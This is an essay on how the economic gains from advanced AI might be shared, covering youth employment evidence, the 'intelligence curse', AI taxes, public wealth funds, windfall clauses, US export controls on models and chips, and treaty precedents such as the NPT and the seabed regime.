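The most discussed evidence comes from payrolls. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or do, and split them into five groups. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore at

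0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 81%

of where it would be if it had kept pace, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show nothing comparable. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them instead of helping them do it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began to diverge before ChatGPT was released, the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is bigger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also find no widespread job loss. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

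In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to study the class of 2026. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who have left education. Unemployment in this group always jumps when students graduate, so they compared June, July and August with the same months in the previous four years. The rate in summer 2026 was 7.3%, higher than a year before but within the normal range, according to Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*. It didn't rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or for young people who have no degree. Including graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure didn't rise significantly either.

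Both studies can be right. A graduate who hoped to write software and took a job in a hospital office is missing from the software payroll, but the household survey counts her as employed. The survey also includes too few people in narrow groups to give precise estimates, so it could miss a modest effect.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, because managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily people in an occupation can work from home. But the Stanford gap persists after Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for remote work, so remote work is probably not the full explanation.

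Other studies also disagree. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over ten quarters in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, which counts against AI as the cause, since few firms could have reorganised their work that fast. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 firms, in which those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level staff by 12% over two years. But a fast-growing firm can afford both more staff and more AI, so this doesn't show that one led to the other.

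Researchers don't agree on which young people are losing out, either. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees. It concludes that AI probably isn't the cause, since graduates' jobs are more exposed to AI. But *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that within exposed occupations, the decline fell on young workers without a degree.

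AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some occupations. None of these studies shows income moving from wages to capital across the economy, so the case for new ways of sharing the gains rests mostly on what more capable AI might do.

### The intelligence curse

Losing wage taxes could change a government's priorities as well as its budget. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful people will stop investing in the rest of the population once they no longer need its work. A government that relies on wage taxes has a selfish reason to pay for schools, since better-educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If its money comes from AI companies instead, educating workers doesn't raise its revenue in this way.

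Drago compares this with countries that depend on oil. Development economists speak of a "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in minerals tend to do worse in the long run than countries without them. The economist Paul Krugman calls the idea familiar but controversial.

For the curse to take hold, people who lost their economic usefulness would also have to lose their political power. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom will never work again, partly because pensioners vote. People could lose their political power if AI replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers need, and this is how power might begin to concentrate.

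Some oil states have shared their wealth. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found a big oil field in the North Sea in 1969. It taxes oil profits at 78% and saves the state's oil income in a fund, which was worth about $2 trillion in 2025, or about $350,000 per Norwegian. Its politicians aim to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens public jobs and free health care and don't tax their wages. But their ruling families keep most of the political power, and the foreign workers who make up most of the population get much less.

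A state can get rich from something other than its people's work and still look after them. It seems to help a great deal if people can hold their government to account before the money arrives. Even then, people aren't guaranteed a share. In 2016, after oil prices fell, Alaska's governor cut residents' dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

None of these places is a full test of the intelligence curse. In Norway, for example, most adults have jobs and the state still needs their taxes. In their summary of the series, Drago and Laine propose developing technologies that keep people economically relevant. That would help, but a firm that can replace its staff cheaply will usually do so. It seems safer to write the rules for sharing the gains while governments still depend on workers.

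### Comparing the options

| Instrument | Who pays | Who receives | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | Owners of profitable companies | Whoever benefits from public spending | Companies report their profits in low-tax countries |
| Tax on capital, such as chips and robots | Owners of the equipment | Whoever benefits from public spending | Owners build elsewhere or invest less |
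| Tax on AI use | Mostly customers, through higher prices | Whoever benefits from public spending | It discourages useful work |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers if it buys shares, or shareholders if companies must hand them over | The government, or residents through dividends | The government profits from companies it regulates |
| Cash payments | Taxpayers, or the fund | Everyone, or people who lost their jobs | Payments are too small, or a later government cuts them |
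| Public access to AI | Taxpayers, or developers as a condition of doing business | Schools, small firms or everyone | Access doesn't replace a lost wage |
| Charitable ownership | Founders and other shareholders | Whomever the charity chooses | The public has no say |

### Taxing profits, capital and AI use

In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to tax services that consumers buy, but not productive investment. If a drug company pays tax on the AI it uses to look for new medicines, it will look for fewer of them. A tax on a family's AI tutor doesn't have that effect. Value-added tax already makes this distinction, because businesses can claim back the tax on what they buy. But a tax on consumption takes a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's, so the government would need to give some of the money back.

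Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily. A rent here is income from something nobody can make more of, such as land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset. The owner can't respond to the tax by cutting production. In practice, it is hard to tell how much of an AI company's profit is rent and how much is an ordinary reward for taking risks.

Their advice changes if AI systems come to produce and absorb most of the economy's value themselves. Governments would then have to tax the systems' own accumulation of resources, which Korinek and Lockwood treat like a harvest. Someone who catches too many fish this year will have fewer next year, so the best tax rate depends on how much people care about the future. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic council, but the paper's disclosure says that the company had no input.)

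Some proposals would also tax investment. In the model of *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes the best policy once office workers start to consider manual jobs, which the paper says could happen soon. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that capital moves across borders much more easily than workers do, so taxing it may require cooperation between countries. Taxing the use of AI has an advantage here, because companies can move data centres abroad but customers usually stay where they are.

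Any of these taxes needs a workable definition of what it covers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews older proposals for a robot tax, which critics found hard to define and administer. The tokens that a model reads and writes are easier to count. But a better model may need fewer of them for the same job, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines would have to report its own use.

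A tax on AI sales wouldn't raise much yet. Last summer, Anthropic's sales were running at $65 billion a year. A 10% tax on all of them, including the many made abroad, would have raised $6.5 billion a year, or about $19 for each US resident.

### Should the government own part of the companies?

A government that owns shares in AI companies would gain automatically if those companies became extremely valuable. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the American government to hold 50% of the major AI companies in a fund that he values at $7 trillion (Cameron 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism*). President Trump also says he wants the public to get a cut (Hembree 2026, *Who Gets the AI Money?*), and his administration has already taken a stake in the chip maker Intel. A poll in July found that most Americans thought AI companies should hand over half their stock (Tilo 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins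 major support as corporate trust collapses*).

Sanders cites Norway's and Alaska's funds as precedents, but Cameron thinks Silicon Valley companies are too different from the industries that usually pay into such funds. The objection has some merit, because oil brings in cash as soon as a country sells it, while shares in an AI company may pay no dividend for years and could lose most of their value.

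Norway's fund also invests only abroad, so it has no stake in the companies that the Norwegian government regulates. An American AI fund would have a conflict of interest, because it would own shares in companies that the American government regulates. If officials halted a dangerous model and AI shares fell by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies may want government shareholders as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

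If a government held its stake in AI companies as non-voting shares, in a fund run by managers whom ministers couldn't dismiss at will, there would be less danger of a president using the stake to control the companies. The government would still benefit from high share prices, which would give it a reason to protect the companies. That reason would be weaker if the fund also held shares in many other industries.

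Other countries have less to claim. Malaysia, for example, has no frontier developer whose shares it could demand. Even so, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 25 November that the country was exploring an AI wealth fund and that he agreed in principle with Sanders's idea, according to Anews' *Malaysia considers AI wealth fund to share economic gains with citizens* (2026). His government hasn't said how it would finance the fund, who would qualify or when payments could start, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. Malaysia can also set conditions for data centres. Anwar said that Google, which is investing $15 billion there, has to spend 600 million ringgit ($146 million, or about 1% of the investment) on water supply and train 1,000 young people.

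### Shares that companies give away

Some developers have promised part of their value to the public without being legally required to. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Later sales of new shares will have reduced the percentage. The foundation planned to spend an initial $25 billion on health research and on making society more resilient to AI. It also appoints the company's directors, but most of its own directors sat on the company's board too. They would have to be unusually firm to order a pause that cost the charity billions.

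Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that it would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The money could go to charities, to workers affected by AI, or directly to particular groups of people. The fund, the co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their shares, and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together commit about 20% of Anthropic to public purposes.

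The fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which hadn't yet disclosed who would oversee it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The board may also add 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but doesn't have to. If Anthropic's value reached ten times the baseline and the board made every addition, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 15% with each 50% rise measured from the previous step, or to 41% with each measured as half the baseline.

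Elon Musk advised giving the shares "directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. That week he said he intended to give every child in America one share in his company SpaceX (Mint's *Safety net cue*). With a direct gift, no board can choose favourites, but people who need money will sell their shares early, and children born later get nothing. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to donate part of any extraordinary profits, so it gives nothing away until those profits exist.

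### Cash or access to AI?

A government that has collected money or shares still has to decide what people get. Cash lets people choose what to spend it on, and a regular payment creates voters who will defend it, as has happened with Alaska's annual dividend. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no overall fall in employment from the dividend, though more people worked part-time. This eases the common fear that people with a guaranteed payment will stop working, but the dividend is only about $1,000 or $2,000 a year, and a payment large enough to live on could have a different effect.

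Public access means giving people AI itself to use. In 2025, for example, Estonia began a programme to provide AI tools to about 20,000 secondary-school pupils. Access could help a small firm compete with a large one, or a patient without a doctor get decent advice. It does less for someone who has lost their job to the same AI. It also makes people dependent on the supplier, which could steer the AI's answers. At an ordinary price of $20 a month, subscriptions for all 340 million US residents would cost about $82 billion a year, though a government could probably negotiate a discount.

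### What a 5% stake would pay

Imagine a public fund that owns 5% of two AI companies worth $3 trillion together. It holds $150 billion. If it pays out 4% a year, the yearly payment to each US resident is

0.04 × $150 billion / 340 million ≈ $18

The payments total $6 billion a year. Unless the companies pay large enough dividends, the fund has to sell shares to cover them. If it sold 4% of its shares every year, its stake would fall from 5% to about 3.3% after ten years, and share prices would have to rise to maintain the payments.

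Even owning both companies outright would pay each resident only about $350 a year. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would pay about $820, provided the shares kept their value after the government took half of them. A $1,000 payment would require a fund of $8.5 trillion. If that fund came from a 5% stake, the companies would have to be worth $170 trillion, probably more than all the world's listed shares today.

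The fund could also own shares in a wider range of companies. If the gains from AI go mostly to chip makers, or to banks and retailers that employ fewer people, a fund with shares in two AI developers will miss most of them. Taking a share of all large companies' profits, through taxes or stock, would capture more of the gains.

Paying fewer people would make a difference immediately, since the same $6 billion would give $6,000 each to a million people who had lost their jobs. If the money were only for people who lost their jobs to AI, someone would have to decide who they were, which economists with millions of payroll records can't yet do. Helping everyone who loses a job, whatever the reason, would be simpler.

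A small fund may still be worth setting up as insurance. If AI doesn't replace much labour, people will keep their wages and won't need the money. If it does, the AI companies could be worth many times more, and the fund would grow when people needed it. This works only if the public secures its stake before then. A legislature could require the stake to rise as wages' share of national income falls, instead of leaving that choice to a company's board.

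## How could the gains reach other countries?

National funds and taxes do little for a country when its losses become profits abroad. Suppose an American bank pays a call centre in Manila $1 million a year to answer customers' questions, then switches to an AI service that costs $200,000. The Philippines loses $1 million in export earnings. The bank's owners keep $800,000 and the AI company receives the rest, all in the United States. The American government can tax those gains to help Americans who lose their jobs, but the Philippine government can't tax them.

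The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2021 that AI could undo what developing countries have gained by joining the world economy. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes the warning but adds that the two economists thought concerted policy could prevent this.

### Where the chips and the developers are

Five of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded last summer are American, three are Chinese and one is French. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, and China about 15%, though those clusters held only a minority of the world's AI chips. Researchers at Oxford University found AI data centres in only about 30 countries that year.

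Most countries can't catch up by themselves, because training a single large language model can cost $300–400 million, according to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026). Many people also can't use the resulting models, because two billion have no internet access and one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude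 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company has an interest in saying so, but the order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, provided they do it through a transparent legal process.

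Two weeks later, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted (Fortune, 2026). These organisations were American, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government lifted the whole order on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Sam Altman complained about "the idea of the government picking the customers".

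The damage abroad was probably modest, because Americans lost access too, Anthropic's older models kept working, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. But hospitals in Nairobi and Boston face the same hackers, and American defenders had priority access to the model best at finding the flaws that hackers use. A longer order would be much riskier for a country that had rebuilt its health service or tax office around one American model.

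### Controls on chips

A country could avoid this dependence by running its own models, but it would need chips, and the United States controls exports of the best ones. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022 but has changed its policy several times. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that export licences for such chips would be refused with case-by-case review. By 11 May, officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, as Lau and colleagues report.

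Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries, so the US Commerce Department released a rule on 16 November 2026 to address this. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at 40% of their peak speed, 750 of these chips would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so the limit is far below the computing power needed for frontier training. The restricted countries include some of the world's poorest, such as Afghanistan, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export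 Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which together have about 600 million people. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Exports to about 40 countries already needed a licence, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). American companies are exempt in the five countries if they report every month. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia with advanced chips more easily than a Malaysian company can, which makes Malaysia more dependent on American suppliers.

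American officials see a high risk that buyers in these five countries will pass chips on, which is a serious reason for the controls. On 23 November they blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian firms. Chips that disappear into unknown data centres would also make any future AI treaty harder to verify. However, courts may strike down the part of the rule on rented computing. The Commerce Department used to advise that export law didn't cover the service of providing computing power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

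### Do other countries have a claim to the gains?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, and they introduce the argument with two cases. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than a century to protect their business. Forceps could have saved some of the mothers and babies who died during that time. Volvo, by contrast, let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties, and the belt spread around the world.

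One reason Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give for sharing the gains is that no company builds AI alone. Companies rely on centuries of mathematics, public research, data from people everywhere, and minerals mined in distant countries. Wages and taxes don't repay all of these people, or don't repay them fairly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also mention that people who bear a technology's risks may deserve compensation. A country that has no AI developer but still suffers AI-assisted attacks could make this claim.

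The argument from contributions doesn't show how much anyone should get. Their argument from human rights is more precise because it concerns basic needs such as food and health, but they concede that it loses its force once people have met those needs. Together, the two arguments support helping the poorest people first much more clearly than they support equal shares.

### Money, access and the means to build

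Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing profits, access and resources.

| What a country receives | What it gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Money | It can pay for what it needs most, such as clinics or teachers | Donors stop paying, or officials steal the money |
| Access to models that run elsewhere | Its doctors, teachers and businesses can use strong AI without owning chips | The supplier, or the supplier's government, cuts it off |
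| The means to build: chips, training for engineers, and model weights | It can adapt models to its own languages and keep running them whatever others decide | The equipment is expensive and soon out of date, and people can use it to do harm |

Suppose a country of 10 million people has $100 million to spend for one year. As cash, that is $10 each. At $20 a month, it would buy subscriptions for about 417,000 people, perhaps enough for every teacher, nurse and doctor. If chips rent for $2 an hour, it would pay for

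$100 million / $2 = 50 million chip-hours

or about 5,700 chips running all year. They could do only about 70% of the work in a training run of 10^26 operations, so the country couldn't build a frontier model with them. But they would be ample for adapting open-weight models and running them for public services.

Several countries could share the cost of computing centres. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends public centres, partly funded by development banks, with an explicit duty to serve developing countries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a larger version modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share equipment that few of them could afford alone. Such a centre could train frontier models and license organisations in each country to offer them. Members would still depend on whichever country hosted the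 machines.

Markets will spread some benefits without any deliberate sharing, a distinction Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) draw in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*. Mobile phones reached most poor countries because people found them worth buying, and the phones helped with work, schooling and emergencies. Free chatbots and open-weight models may do the same. Markets are less likely to serve people who have no internet connection or whose language has few paying customers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) therefore proposes an international body that would buy or develop AI for neglected countries, much as vaccine programmes negotiate bulk contracts with drug companies.

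### The windfall clause

A windfall clause, a company's promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, needs a formula for how much the company owes. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest rates that rise by bracket, like those of an income tax. The brackets are based on the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

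| Part of the yearly profit, as a share of world product | Share given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Take a world product of $120 trillion and a company that earns 2% of it, or $2.4 trillion. It keeps the first $120 billion. It gives 1% of the next $1,080 billion and 20% of the last $1,200 billion:

0.01 × $1,080 billion + 0.20 × $1,200 billion ≈ $251 billion

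That is about $31 for each person in the world. If the money went only to the poorest tenth, each of them would get about $306, more than three months' income for someone who lives on $3 a day. The total is also more than the roughly $212 billion that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024.

But a profit of $2.4 trillion is about 15 times the profit the oil company Saudi Aramco made in 2022, one of the most profitable years any company has had. Anthropic would have owed nothing last summer even if all its sales, then running at $65 billion a year, had been profit.

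The clause also depends heavily on one company earning most of the money. If two companies each earned $1.2 trillion, they would owe $10.8 billion each, and the world would receive less than $22 billion instead of $251 billion. A single company could likewise owe less by splitting itself in two, so the contract would have to count related companies together.

The best time to get a company to promise to share its gains is before it expects to have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. They estimate that its promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million, discounted to today, which is around 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A board could probably defend that to shareholders. For a company with a 20% chance, the same promise would have an expected cost of $13 billion.

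O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxing windfalls might be better overall, since elected governments would decide how to spend the money. The clause's advantage is that its money can go to other countries. At the American rate of 21%, a tax on the $2.4 trillion would raise about $504 billion, twice as much as the clause, but the US government would have no duty to share any of it. The government could also tax away the money meant for the clause, and a company that owed $251 billion could hire excellent lawyers to look for loopholes. Without a court willing to enforce the contract, poor countries couldn't safely count on the money in their budgets.

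### Peaceful nuclear technology

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to share peaceful nuclear technology, in addition to their commitments on inspections and restraint. Under Article IV, they must facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear uses, with attention to the needs of developing regions. Under Article V, they also promised cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals.

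The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped poor countries treat cancer with radiation, and it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing males sterilised with radiation. But its main fund for such work is only about €100 million a year, less than €1 million for each country it helps. Around 30 countries have nuclear power stations, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Peaceful nuclear explosions turned out to be a bad idea, and nobody ever supplied them.

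Suppliers also became more cautious. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed a group to coordinate their controls and became especially reluctant to sell the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. In 2008 they exempted India from a central restriction, although it still hadn't joined the treaty. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons to get peaceful technology then had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

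A later arrangement is a more useful model for AI. Since 2019 the agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons, so they can get fuel without getting the technology to enrich uranium. A reserve of AI access, on machines that several governments control, could similarly protect a country from another order like June's without giving it the weights.

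### The seabed as a common heritage

In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the deep seabed and its minerals belong to humanity as a whole. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea wrote this principle of "common heritage" into law. Members would set up an international authority to license mining and share the income. A mining company would have to offer two sites, one for developing countries or for the authority's own mining enterprise. The company would also have to sell its technology to the enterprise on fair terms.

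The United States refused to sign, and other industrial countries objected too. To bring them in, negotiators rewrote the mining rules in 1994. They dropped compulsory technology transfer and the members' duty to finance the enterprise's first mine. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not.

By 2025 no company had begun commercial mining under the authority, so there was no mining income to share. Developing countries had received reserved sites and some training for their scientists. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

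Cost and worries about damage to the ocean explain part of the delay. But the dispute over technology came years before anyone could make money from the minerals, and the country that objected most never joined. American developers would probably resist a duty to hand over model weights at least as strongly, since the weights are already very valuable. They might accept sharing income more readily than sharing technology, but they would have to agree to it before the income arrived.

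### Benefits as a reason to accept limits

Many treaties are deals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be seen as payment for genetic resources such as medicinal plants. In an AI treaty, poorer countries could offer to register their chips, admit inspectors and refuse to host secret data centres. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes proposals to reward such countries with AI technology, and to penalise countries that don't join by restricting trade in AI products with them.

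Shared benefits also give members something to lose, which matters because states can't fine each other. Suppose a country could earn $200 million by secretly hosting a banned training run, with a 25% chance that inspectors would find out. If it receives $120 million a year in benefits and would lose ten years of them, its expected loss is

0.25 × 10 × $120 million = $300 million

so cheating no longer pays. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected loss is only $120 million and cheating pays again, so benefits can't replace inspections.

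*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the US government could offer other countries money or monitored access to its companies' best models in return for agreement on security. Such offers work mostly on countries without frontier developers. Kenya would lose very little from a limit on giant training runs, so a modest offer might be enough. No plausible payment would persuade the United States or China to give up a lead in AI. Smaller countries' cooperation still matters because they can host data centres for others, and because better training methods will enable more of them to build dangerous models.

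A benefit can influence a country's behaviour only if the givers can withdraw it, but since June 2026 other countries have had good reason to distrust benefits that Washington can withdraw overnight. A treaty could require a vote of the members and several months' notice before anyone cut off a country, except in emergencies, when a cutoff could take effect immediately but would expire after a few days. Sharing model weights provides no leverage, because a country that breaks the rules can keep them.

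The leaders who signed the Call for Control in September wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries", according to the text published by the President of Finland. Their demands include access to scientific capacity, expertise and testing for every region, but not money, models or chips. These demands are unlikely to persuade a government that expects its country to lose call-centre jobs.

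### Would sharing spread dangerous capability?

India's reactor is a precedent for this objection. A government that receives chips for a university can move them to its intelligence service, and one that receives model weights can remove the safeguards. In either case, the government's own citizens may be the first victims. The consultant behind Mali's surveillance platform began with ordinary access to Claude.

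Withholding everything wouldn't solve this, because anyone can already download open-weight models a few months behind the frontier. It would also leave hospitals in poor countries without comparable tools to defend themselves against attackers who use those models. The risk depends mostly on what donors share. Money adds little new technical capability. If a country uses AI on a supplier's machines, the supplier can watch for misuse, though it may miss some and will learn a good deal about the country's affairs. Model weights and large numbers of chips are the hardest to control once shared.

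It would therefore make sense to start with money, monitored access, and only enough chips to run models for clinics and schools. Donors could share a model's weights once testers had found that the model gave no serious help with biological weapons or similar dangers. Governments that use AI to persecute their opponents are a harder case, because cutting them off also hurts their citizens. Donors could stop dealing with these governments' ministries and offer medical or teaching tools through hospitals, universities and charities, as they often do with ordinary aid.
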